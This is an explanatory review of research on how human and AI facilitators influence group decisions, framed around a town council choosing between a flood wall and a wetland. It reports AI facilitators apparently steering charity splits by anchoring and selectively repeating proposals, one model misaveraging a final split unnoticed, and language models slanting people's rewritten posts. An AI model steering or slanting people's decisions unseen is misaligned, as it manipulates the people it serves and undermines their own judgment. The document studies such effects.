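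Lahtinen and colleagues propose measuring every swap on an attribute where the options don't differ. If the wall and the wetland would take equally long to build, the council could express every swap in weeks of delay. Overvaluing a week by 5% would shrink all the answers in the same proportion, which can't change the winner. The other techniques they propose deal with loss aversion and accumulated error. The facilitator can compare the options with an imaginary one in the middle, change the reference option from question to question, or stop partway, drop the weakest options and start again.

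The talk *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis* describes a test of these techniques on simulated decision makers. They overweighted the measuring stick by 10% to 50% and losses by up to 40%, and half of the settings added random errors. The standard Even Swaps procedure picked the same option as an error-free process in 86% of cases. Three of the new procedures did so in 92% to 94%. A fourth, which combined a neutral measuring stick, an imaginary reference option and restarts, did so in 98% but needed about twice as many swaps.

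Those percentages show that the techniques work against the errors built into the simulation. Real people may make other errors, especially when they get tired of answering twice as many questions. Restarting also risks bringing back the range problem, because removing options narrows the ranges and people may repeat their old weights. A less demanding check would be for the council to go through the swaps twice, once in hectares and once in homes. If the winner changes, the facilitator should tell the councillors that their answers don't settle the choice, rather than pick one of the two runs.

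## How much do human facilitators change what groups decide?

Most of the experiments on anchors and wording tested individuals answering questionnaires. A facilitator in a live meeting also decides who speaks next, sums up the discussion and calls the vote, so adding up the effects of single questions can't predict the facilitator's total effect. Griffith and colleagues' paradox suggests that even a scrupulous facilitator can't help a group without some effect on what it decides, but not how large that effect is. Papamichail's four facilitators were too few to determine its size, but other researchers have randomly assigned facilitators to many groups. Studies at Yale and in São Tomé and Príncipe found large effects, while one in Tanzania found no evidence of any.

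### Moderators who took sides

Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013) reports an experiment in which 107 students in a Yale politics course chose their coursework by majority vote. In autumn 2007, the students split into 24 groups of four to six. They spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, then voted by secret ballot. They then did the same for exams. The results were binding on the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

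A graduate student moderated each group. The moderator was randomly assigned either to stay neutral or to back one option in three scripted statements, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Those who backed the long paper, for example, began by saying that coming up with ideas was the hardest part, and that students could use the short paper as a draft for the long one. Apart from reading the script, moderators who took a side could only nod at arguments for it and shake their heads at the others. They complained afterwards that the script had paralysed them and limited their influence.

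The votes on papers suggest otherwise:

| Moderator's position | Students | Favoured the long paper beforehand | Voted for the long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 (20%) | 7 (17%) |
| Backed three short papers | 34 | 4 (12%) | 1 (3%) |
| Backed the long paper | 32 | 4 (13%) | 12 (38%) |

Support for the short papers was 14 percentage points higher in groups whose moderator backed them than in the neutral groups, and support for the long paper was 20.5 points higher in groups whose moderator backed it.

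The 14-point figure is less reliable. Students in those groups leaned further towards short papers before anyone spoke, and when Spada and Vreeland control for initial preferences, the effect shrinks to 7 points and is no longer statistically significant. The effect also couldn't have been much larger than 14 points, since only 17% of students in the neutral groups voted for the long paper. The 20.5-point figure is more reliable, and rises to 23 points with the same control.

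The exam vote was even more lopsided, with 94% of people in the neutral groups choosing a midterm and a final over a single cumulative exam. The share was 74% in groups whose moderator backed the cumulative exam. Moderators who backed the more popular option had few people left to persuade. Spada and Vreeland put less weight on this vote because the first discussion may have affected the second.

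The moderators didn't change which coursework the class ended up with. Even in the groups where they backed the long paper, the short papers won by 20 votes to 12. A 20-point shift would overturn any majority smaller than about 70%, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the shift would be that large in an evenly divided class. It could be larger, because there would be more people to win over, or smaller, because more students would be willing to argue with the moderator.

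The estimates are also less precise than they look. Spada and Vreeland treat every student as a separate observation because they assigned students to groups at random. But the opinions of students who hear the same moderator and the same arguments tend to shift in similar ways, so 32 students in about seven groups provide less information than 32 students interviewed separately.

Much of this steering was open, since the students could hear which option the moderator favoured and could argue against it. But they didn't know that the researchers had assigned that opinion, which the script presented as a tip from the moderator's own experience. The moderators also gave arguments for the option, so we can't tell whether students deferred to them or were persuaded by a good point about drafts.

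Moderators with a stake in the outcome can be much less restrained. In 2009, one of the two researchers attended weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt and shout at participants. Some moderators warned that critics of the city government would get no city money for their projects.

A rule about taking turns had almost as large an effect at Yale as the moderators' opinions. In some groups, chosen at random, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. This rule increased the vote for the less popular long paper by about 17 points, whatever position the moderator took. It had no significant effect on the exam vote, which may be because too few students were in the minority there, or because the first result was a fluke. If the effect was real, a moderator can change a vote without expressing any opinion,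 by enforcing a rule that most people would consider fair, and so could an automated moderator that only manages turns.

### Leaders of a national forum

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa. Citizens met around the country to discuss economic priorities, including what to do with oil revenue. The organisers chose discussion leaders from among public officials and leaders of civil society groups, and assigned them to meetings at random. Some led more than one meeting, so the researchers could check whether meetings with the same leader reached similar conclusions.

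In a study by Humphreys and colleagues, who led the group accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes on many questions. After allowing for differences between locations, the study still found a statistically significant leader effect at the 95% level in seven of twelve cases. Fewer than one would be expected by chance.

That is strong evidence that leaders mattered, but "a third of the variation" doesn't mean that leaders decided a third of the questions. Humphreys and colleagues explain the connection with a simple model in which each meeting chooses between two options. Let $q$ be the chance that a group would pick the first option if left alone, $\alpha$ the share of leaders who favour that option, and $\beta$ the chance that a leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to reverse it. The share of variation explained by leaders' preferences is then

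$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\beta^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta\,\alpha$$

where $p$ is the overall chance that a meeting ends up with the first option. Under these assumptions $R^2$ can never be larger than $\beta$. If leaders explain a third of the variation, they must be able to get their way at least a third of the time when they disagree with the group. The true figure could be a good deal higher. If groups and leaders are both evenly split, for instance, $R^2$ equals $\beta^2$, so an $R^2$ of one-third means that leaders can reverse 58% of the choices they dislike.

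$R^2$ can also overstate leaders' influence. When there are many leaders with only a few meetings each, meetings run by the same leader will sometimes be similar by chance, which raises $R^2$. Suppose that 35 leaders ran three meetings each. Even if no leader had any influence, leader identity would "explain" about a third of the variation on average, because the expected value of $R^2$ is $(35-1)/(105-1) = 0.33$. The significance tests account for this, so they are better evidence that leaders had an effect than $R^2$ is of how large it was. The lower-bound argument applies only to the part of $R^2$ that isn't due to chance. Humphreys and colleagues have posted their data with confidence intervals for $R^2$ and a note on how to interpret it.

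It is also unclear what the leaders changed. They both moderated the discussions and reported the conclusions, and this leaves at least three possibilities:

- The leader persuaded people.
- People held back opinions that they thought the leader would dislike.
- The leader reported something other than what the group had concluded.

Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that one often can't tell these apart in a particular meeting. They also surveyed individuals and found no significant overall shift in opinion on any question except tax rates, where the average preferred rate fell from 16% to 11% while the median stayed at 10%. Many people's private views may never have moved much, even where the official conclusions did. But leaders could still have persuaded people in different directions, so that the effects cancelled out, or their influence could have worn off before the survey.

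In a separate test, results also varied with the leader's gender on two issues and with the leader's age on another two. These differences accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation. A leader could have had this kind of effect without ever hinting at a preference.

Leaders' opinions are harder to assess because the researchers recorded them a week after the meetings, and the groups might have influenced the leaders by then. Spada and Vreeland think that unlikely because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily swayed.

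### A deliberative poll in Tanzania

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested whether a different format could avoid what had happened in São Tomé. Tanzania had recently discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual GDP. In April 2015, 370 adults from a national sample spent two days in Dar es Salaam discussing what to do with it. They alternated between questioning experts and talking in 25 groups of about 15 people. The researchers formed the groups at random and reshuffled them halfway through, so chance determined which facilitators each participant got.

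The facilitators had instructions to encourage people to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves. The groups did not vote or try to reach a consensus. Participants gave their final opinions privately, by phone, some weeks later.

The event raised support for exporting the gas by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered support for distributing the revenue as cash by 0.29, compared with the control group. A video about the gas, shown to another group without discussion, had no significant effect on opinions.

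But participants didn't move towards their own facilitator's views. For every one-unit difference in the facilitator's initial view, participants' later views differed by only 0.023 on the researchers' standardised scales (standard error 0.026). The top of the 95% confidence interval is below 0.08, which is small compared with the effect of the event as a whole.

Sandefur and colleagues also found that which group a person had been in made no significant difference overall. This test doesn't depend on knowing what the facilitators thought, so it could in principle have detected the effects of a facilitator's manner, or of one forceful participant. Not needing the facilitators' views is an advantage because people's survey answers were unstable. Their initial answers about exporting gas were almost unrelated to their later ones, and the relationship for cash payments was modest. If the facilitators'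 answers were equally unstable, the researchers had a poor measure of the facilitators' beliefs and would have underestimated any real pull towards them.

The evidence on summaries is less reassuring. Because the leaders in São Tomé had reported the conclusions, Sandefur and colleagues had facilitators and independent note-takers describe where each group stood, then checked whether these descriptions leaned towards the facilitator's own views. They report no relationship, but one of the two coefficients is −0.35 and clearly significant, so those summaries leaned away from the facilitator's views. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the facilitators or the note-takers wrote them. Facilitators trying hard to be fair may have overcorrected, or the result may be due to chance. The main results are unaffected because they come from the private poll, but a biased summary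 could mislead a council that relied on its facilitator to write one.

### Why did the studies get different results?

The facilitators had very different jobs in the three studies.

| | Yale | São Tomé and Príncipe | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the groups | Graduate students | Officials and civil society leaders | Trained facilitators |
| Their role | Read a neutral or one-sided script | Moderate the meeting and report its conclusions | Encourage discussion without giving opinions |
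| How opinions were recorded | Secret ballot straight after discussion | Conclusions of the meeting | Private phone poll weeks later |
| Effect | About 20 points towards the unpopular option | Often over a third of variation between meetings | No pull towards facilitators' views detected |

The Tanzanian result is good evidence that facilitators don't always pull groups noticeably towards their own opinions. Sandefur and colleagues attribute this to careful training and supervision, balanced briefing materials, private answers and the absence of any need for consensus. Each explanation is plausible, but all these conditions were present at once, and the participants and questions also differed from those in São Tomé. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two countries which conditions mattered, or conclude that training facilitators is enough.

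The timing of the measurements could also explain part of the difference. Influence that wears off within a few weeks would not show up in a later phone poll, but it could still change a decision that a council makes before going home.

Other experiments don't settle whether a moderator's stated opinion is what matters most. Spada and Vreeland cite a study by Farrar and colleagues in which active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, led to no robust differences in policy opinions. That fits the idea, but the turn-taking result at Yale and an experiment by Fulwider are harder to explain this way. In Fulwider's experiment, simply having a moderator made people more likely to change their minds.

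Neither the São Tomé nor the Tanzanian design could detect steering in the same direction by every facilitator. Both compared groups that had different facilitators, and a shared push would have moved all the groups together. Humphreys and colleagues say they can't assess the total effect of leadership because every meeting had a leader. In Tanzania, a push shared by all the facilitators would look like an effect of deliberation.

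Moderators can push groups in the same direction without coordinating. Spada and Vreeland point out that groups in laboratory experiments, which usually have no moderator, tend to become more extreme, while groups in deliberative polls, which have professional moderators, do not. They suggest that moderators trained in conflict resolution may prefer agreement and unintentionally lead people towards it.

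The Tanzanian data provide a partial test of one version of this worry, that the facilitators all nudged people towards the opinions of the educated elite. The researchers separately polled Tanzanian officials, academics and NGO staff. Participants moved closer to this group's view on cash payments but further from it on exporting gas. A general push towards elite opinion therefore seems unlikely, though the facilitators could still have all pushed the same way on a single topic.

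A town council also can't adopt the Tanzanian format in full. Its members could record their weights in private, but they would still have to combine those weights and choose between the wall and the wetland. Someone has to run that stage, which is where the leaders in São Tomé had the most room to influence the result.

### Steering by order alone

A facilitator can also steer a group without expressing an opinion or misreporting anyone else's. Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, did this at their flying club and described it in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977). When the club had to choose aircraft for its fleet, Levine and Plott designed the agenda as a series of votes that would lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

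The method relies on the fact that a group with many options rarely votes on all of them at once. It answers a series of questions, and each answer eliminates some of the options. The flood decision shows how this works. Suppose the council skips the weights and decides by majority vote between the flood wall, the wetland and the low wall, and that three councillors rank them as follows:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
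|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flood wall | Wetland | Low wall |
| B | Low wall | Wetland | Flood wall |
| C | Wetland | Low wall | Flood wall |

The wetland would beat either of the other options two to one in a direct vote. But suppose the facilitator opens with "Do we want a wall of some kind?" A and B both say yes, because each one's favourite option is a wall, and the wetland is eliminated. In the second vote, B and C choose the low wall over the flood wall.

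If the facilitator had opened with "Do we want the full-height flood wall?", B and C would have said no, and A and C would then have chosen the wetland over the low wall. The opening question changes what the town builds, even though both questions sound reasonable, every councillor votes honestly, and the majority wins every vote.

Councillor A could have prevented the first result by voting against walls. That would have led to the wetland, A's second choice, instead of the low wall, A's last. But A would have needed to know how B and C ranked the options. A facilitator who has interviewed everyone separately may be the only person who knows this, and so the only one who can predict the outcome of each opening question. A show of hands on all three options before the first vote would give the councillors much of the same information.

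The flying club chose its fleet only once, so its members might have chosen the same aircraft under another agenda. Plott and Levine therefore then ran laboratory experiments, reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid committee members according to which option won, so they knew what each person ought to prefer, and then varied the agenda. Committees with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas.

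Scoring every option with the same weights stops the facilitator from influencing the result through the order of comparison, because the model compares all the options at once. The facilitator regains that power by narrowing the list in stages before the scoring starts. For example, they might ask the council to decide first whether it wants a wall, which sounds like a sensible way to save time. If the council rules out a wetland in that vote, the model can't recommend it.

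## What have AI facilitators done to the decisions of live groups?

AI facilitators usually work under instructions much like those given to human facilitators in Tanzania, who had to keep their opinions to themselves and had no detectable influence on participants. The most direct evidence of how an AI facilitator affects a choice between values comes from two experiments that Parisi and colleagues ran in November 2025.

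### Dividing money among charities

Groups of three strangers met in a text chat to divide a donation budget. Each group did this three times, each time with three different charities from a list of nine that included a women's fund, an animal welfare fund and humanitarian aid for Sudan. Participants split the money privately, chatted for five minutes, then split it privately again. The group's decision was the average of its three final splits. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on how $7,200 in real donations was divided.

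Splitting a budget among three charities is much like splitting 100 points among three criteria, so the task resembles weighting.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models given the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. The summarising facilitator could sum up the discussion and suggest next steps, but was told not to suggest amounts. The problem-spotting facilitator watched for six problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and usually responded with a question. Each group also had one discussion with no facilitator. Participants knew when an AI was in the chat, but not its instructions.

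| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score during discussion | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Words written by the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
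| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

The agreement score is 100 when all three people give identical splits. Neither facilitator changed the score significantly, but there was little room for improvement because the median group without a facilitator scored 100.

Participation didn't become more equal either. The problem-spotting facilitator invited quiet members to speak 251 times in 225 discussions, with almost no effect on how evenly people contributed. Many participants still praised the facilitators for including everyone, which Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". That term may be too harsh, because counting messages doesn't show whether anyone took a quiet person's point seriously. But when participants rated each round separately, they felt no more heard in the facilitated rounds.

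Parisi and colleagues report a clear preference for facilitated discussions. However, two of the three discussions had a facilitator, so two-thirds of people choosing at random would prefer a facilitated one. The comments suggest the real figure may be close to that. People who preferred no facilitator left 239 comments mentioning that the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator. Participants who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to have this preference.

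The paper also says that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered, but its published survey has no question about trust. The survey asks whether people were comfortable with the AI and found it productive, but only after facilitated rounds, so those answers have no baseline. The experiment supports the weaker claim that many people liked a facilitator that may have been shifting their decisions.

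### How solid is the steering result?

The largest shift was the 5.5 points that the Global Fund for Women lost with the problem-spotting facilitator. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more money to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups in the second experiment did. The first experiment had no unfacilitated groups of its own to compare against.

The effect was small in dollars. If we ignore the extra weight for agreement, the two facilitators together cost the women's fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second experiment gave away. But a shift of 5.5 points would be enough to reverse the town council's result. If a facilitator lowered habitat's weight from 30% to 24.5%, and the weights for cost and homes rose proportionally, the wall would beat the wetland by 0.65 to 0.58 instead of narrowly losing to it.

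Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory. They designed the experiments to measure agreement and didn't choose the sample size with single charities in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, so about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The reported result for the women's fund (p < 0.001) would survive a correction for 18 comparisons.

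This result may not remain significant after correcting for grouping. Each group discussed the women's fund only once, so each condition has about 75 groups, or 225 people. As at Yale, people in the same group aren't independent observations. If all three members of each group agree perfectly and the test counts them separately, the standard error is too small by a factor of √3, and correcting it would change p = 0.001 to about p = 0.06.

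Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations, and report no adjustment for group membership. They don't say whether they tested individuals or group averages, but individuals seem more likely. With 75 group averages per condition, a shift of 3.8 points could reach p < 0.001 only if the averages had a standard deviation of about 7 points or less. That seems too small for a task in which some groups gave a charity half the money and others gave it nothing.

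The two shifts against the women's fund also don't confirm each other as much as they seem to, because both are measured against the same unfacilitated groups. If those groups happened to contain more people who cared about women's rights, both facilitators would appear to have cut the fund's share. The private splits made before each discussion could help rule this out, but the published comparison uses only the splits made afterwards.

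The result is a good reason to test AI facilitators for steering, but only weak evidence about how much they steer or which charities lose. The design also makes it hard to tell whether longer meetings would increase or reduce steering. Because groups gained influence by agreeing, members had a reason to accept whatever split was on the screen, and five minutes gave them little time to question it. A longer meeting would give members more time to object, but also give the facilitator more chances to repeat itself. There was also no human facilitator for comparison, so the models may have steered no more than a person would have.

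### From a summary to an anchor

Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators steered groups by restating people's proposals. When a participant suggests an unusual split and the facilitator includes it in a summary, the split looks more important than it did when one stranger typed it. This is the anchoring effect from the rent experiment, except that the anchor comes from a member of the group.

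One of the published transcripts from the first experiment shows how this might happen. The group was dividing the money among two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans. One participant had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing and split the money equally between the animal charities. Gemini mentioned the 20% once but repeated the 50/50/0 split in five messages within a minute and a half. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody did, and the group settled on zero. The participants may well have chosen zero anyway, since they all preferred animals and were congratulating each other on that when the chat closed.

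GPT-5 mini went further in another group. Before anyone had stated a view, it offered three splits "to seed the discussion" and labelled one "urgent need", which one participant picked. The facilitator then kept averaging people's numbers and asking them to accept the result. Near the end, a participant who had earlier wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% each for children and Sudan wrote "go 40-40-20", then "20 for rainforest". The facilitator mistakenly gave the 40 to the rainforest and the 20 to Sudan. Its final proposal was 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for Sudan, when the correct averages were about 14%, 34% and 52%. The chat ended four seconds later, before anyone could correct it.

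That error moved seven points, more than the shift in the headline result. It looked like plain arithmetic, with the calculation written out. The experiment's three models were all small, fast ones from 2025, and a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a facilitator that makes no mistakes can offer opening numbers and repeat one person's proposal.

The transcripts support the proposed mechanism more strongly than the broader evidence does. If summaries were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have steered more than the problem-spotting one, but the women's fund lost more with the problem-spotting one. Parisi and colleagues also note that shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated participants' answers varied more. This fits their explanation, since there would be more outlying proposals to repeat, but chance differences would also be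 larger for those charities.

Repeating outliers also doesn't explain why many groups would move in the same direction, unless the outlying proposals lean one way or the facilitator is selective about which ones it repeats. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning groups to have the facilitator restate either every proposal or none.

Instructions meant to keep a facilitator neutral can still favour one side. The prompt for the summarising facilitator included a rule against taking sides, but also a sample reply in which everyone seemed to want to help "people over planet". Nobody has shown that this affected the results, and the women's fund, a charity for people, lost money. Still, a council that asked a model to be neutral between homes and habitat would want to remove such an example.

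### Tasks with a right answer

When a group's choice can be right or wrong, researchers can tell whether a facilitator's influence helped. They often use a hidden-profile task, in which each member gets different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining those facts. Groups tend to struggle with this because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a task of this kind, choosing the best of three candidates for a university job. After each new message, one language model rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative. If the top option scored above 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the message. Neither model was given the candidates' ratings. In some groups the facilitator posted in the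 shared chat, and in others it messaged each member privately.

With either kind of AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups reached the right answer, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. This is good evidence that a model can help a group without knowing the answer.

But Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so the score could rise because more groups agreed or because groups became better at choosing. They also report odds ratios for unanimous votes, from which one can work out the number of unanimous groups:

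| | No facilitator | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Unanimous | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from more groups agreeing. Once a group was unanimous, it was about as likely to be right with a facilitator as without one. The extra agreement was still useful in the hiring task, since most of the additional unanimous groups picked the right person. In a choice between homes and habitat, unanimity alone has no such benefit. A council might have good reasons to stay divided, and a facilitator that turned a two-to-one split into a unanimous vote could be hiding the disagreement.

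Arguing for an alternative is also different when nobody can check the answer. Whether the council leans towards the wall or the wetland, this facilitator makes a case for something else. That doesn't favour the same option in every group, but it does work against whichever one is ahead. Private messages are another problem, because members can't see what the facilitator has told the others. Participants rated the shared version higher on seven of eight questions, and some of those who got private messages complained that everyone was hearing something different.

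In a larger experiment, better discussion didn't lead to better choices. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five each chose a host city for a sporting event. Each group had no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds. Neither the human nor the AI had any facts about the cities.

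| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned pointed to the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts, on average, than groups without a facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI called on people by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% of the human facilitator's. Some participants said this made them contribute, and others felt singled out.

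The differences in the final choice weren't significant. With 70 groups per condition, the AI's effect compared with no facilitator could plausibly range from a 23-point drop to a 7-point gain, which still excludes an improvement as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found. Alsobay and colleagues analysed whole groups rather than individuals, so their estimate doesn't have the grouping problem that may affect the charity result.

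In the city task, the main obstacle was what people believed at the start. Every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, and groups gave facts about that city more weight than facts about the best one. In the hiring task, members began with facts that pointed to different candidates, so discussion had no shared favourite to overcome. Many hiring groups without a facilitator were also split, while about nine in ten city groups reported a unanimous decision. If AI facilitation works largely by helping people agree, it had much less room to help in the city task. The models and the timing of their messages also differed between the tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

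The city task is a warning for the council. A facilitator might get a quiet councillor to mention that the marsh protects the drinking water, and everyone might still give the marsh as little weight as before. Pooling facts would improve the meeting, but it wouldn't show that the councillors had considered those facts when setting their weights.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known earlier system, the Habermas Machine, writes statements for a group to endorse but doesn't run a conversation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built it, and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

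The process has five steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model writes many candidate group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines those rankings in a simulated election.
3. Participants rank the leading statements themselves.
4. They privately criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions.
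5. They rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but saw no difference in how fairly the two summed up people's opinions.

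The process also changed what people thought. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, which rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, but it rose when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the format may matter more than who writes the statement.

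The results most relevant to steering come from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Its groups all discussed the same nine questions, and on five of these, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
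| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Only the changes on prisons and asylum were statistically strong. The asylum change turned a minority into a narrow majority, enough to change the result of a vote.

Separate groups may well move in the same direction if people hear good arguments, but they would also do so if the machine influenced each group in the same way. The assembly had no comparison group that discussed these questions without the machine to help tell these explanations apart. A language model can add a slant even when rewriting one person's text, so Tessler and colleagues checked for one. They measured how often a group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion, and tested whether groups with more such statements moved further towards agreeing. They found no significant relationship (b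 = 0.11, standard error 0.07).

That is some evidence against a slant, but it doesn't rule one out. The estimate is positive, and its margin of error includes a moderate effect. The software also measured opinion only roughly. Its scores for people's written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings, and this noise makes a real relationship harder to detect. More importantly, the test compares groups with each other, so, like the Tanzanian study, it couldn't detect a slant that was the same in every group.

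The results for minority views are more reassuring. People who held the minority view made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions exactly that weight. After criticism, the weight rose to 36%. Whether this increase is fair is a value judgment, and a council might reasonably want to know about it in advance.

Later critics have mostly objected to the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several of these objections. It cites Volpe's 2025 argument that designing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't make consensus the goal of discussion. It also cites Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had already replied to part of this by noting that a group can endorse a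 statement that sets out its disagreement. That is a fair answer for a discussion, but less so for the council, which has to build something.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine predicts which statements people will prefer instead of asking them. Participants in the experiments still voted on the statements they saw, so a wrong prediction couldn't impose a statement on them, but it could stop them from voting on one they would have preferred. The system therefore has some of the agenda control that Levine and Plott had at their flying club, though without anyone planning the result.

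### Newer trials

A small Dutch experiment suggests that looking for common ground can push a group in one direction. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, had students discuss two climate policies with two kinds of AI. One summarised the discussion and looked for agreement. The other introduced the viewpoint of a kind of person missing from the group, based on a survey of more than 12,000 people. More students moved further in the direction their group already leaned when they used the common-ground AI, while more kept their original positions with the other.

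Only 16 students in four groups took part, so the result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a finding to rely on. It also doesn't show that introducing missing viewpoints is neutral, because the AI has to choose whose viewpoint is missing. In the flood case, it could introduce the viewpoint of a homeowner by the river or that of a birdwatcher.

A much larger trial took place in Finland in spring 2026, when the University of Turku invited its undergraduates to an event called the Student Compass to recommend how it should handle AI in its courses. The university's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass* reports that 680 volunteered and the researchers selected 591. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, reports that about 400 took part in the experiment. The researchers separately varied whether students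 used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped to bring their viewpoints together.

This design could show which of the two uses changes people's attitudes, which none of the experiments above can do. The study is also an unusually good place to look for steering, because an AI system was helping students decide how much AI their university should allow. The abstract by Jäske and colleagues lists knowledge, attitudes, trust and perceived quality among the outcomes, but gives no results. To find out whether the AI steered the decisions, the researchers would also need to compare recommendations from groups with and without it.

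Other trials include the human comparison that the charity experiments lack. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares an automated moderator with human moderators, both online and face to face. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people in a buyer-seller dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. A mediator's effect on who gets what is easier to see in a dispute, where two sides have opposed interests, than in a council where everyone wants some of everything.

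## How can an AI's leanings enter a group's decision unnoticed?

The charity experiments couldn't settle how much AI facilitators steer groups. But language models do have leanings, meaning their output tends to favour one side of a question. Experiments outside live meetings show how a leaning can reach people who never asked for the model's opinion. This can happen when the model rewords what somebody said, asks questions, supplies facts, or follows instructions that the group hasn't seen.

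### Rewording what people said

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and atheism. They asked the models either to improve a social media post or to draft one from a single-sentence argument, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

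The researchers used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then compared the originals with the new versions. They left out any version that had switched sides, reasoning that its writer would probably have rejected it. Opinions still shifted in the remaining versions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main set except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar shifts.

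The topics on which Gemma leaned "in favour" included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may be a general tendency to sound positive rather than a political leaning. That could still matter to the town council, because a model that makes every comment a little more favourable helps whichever option the meeting is about, whether that is "the wetland proposal" or "the wall proposal".

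Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions. These opinions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the shifts, so they account for about 17% of the variation. On atheism, the models even expressed favorable opinions when asked but pushed other people's posts against it. A council therefore can't learn much about a facilitator's summaries by asking for its opinion on wetlands.

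That study used software for scoring, so it doesn't show that readers would notice any difference. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers. In it, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

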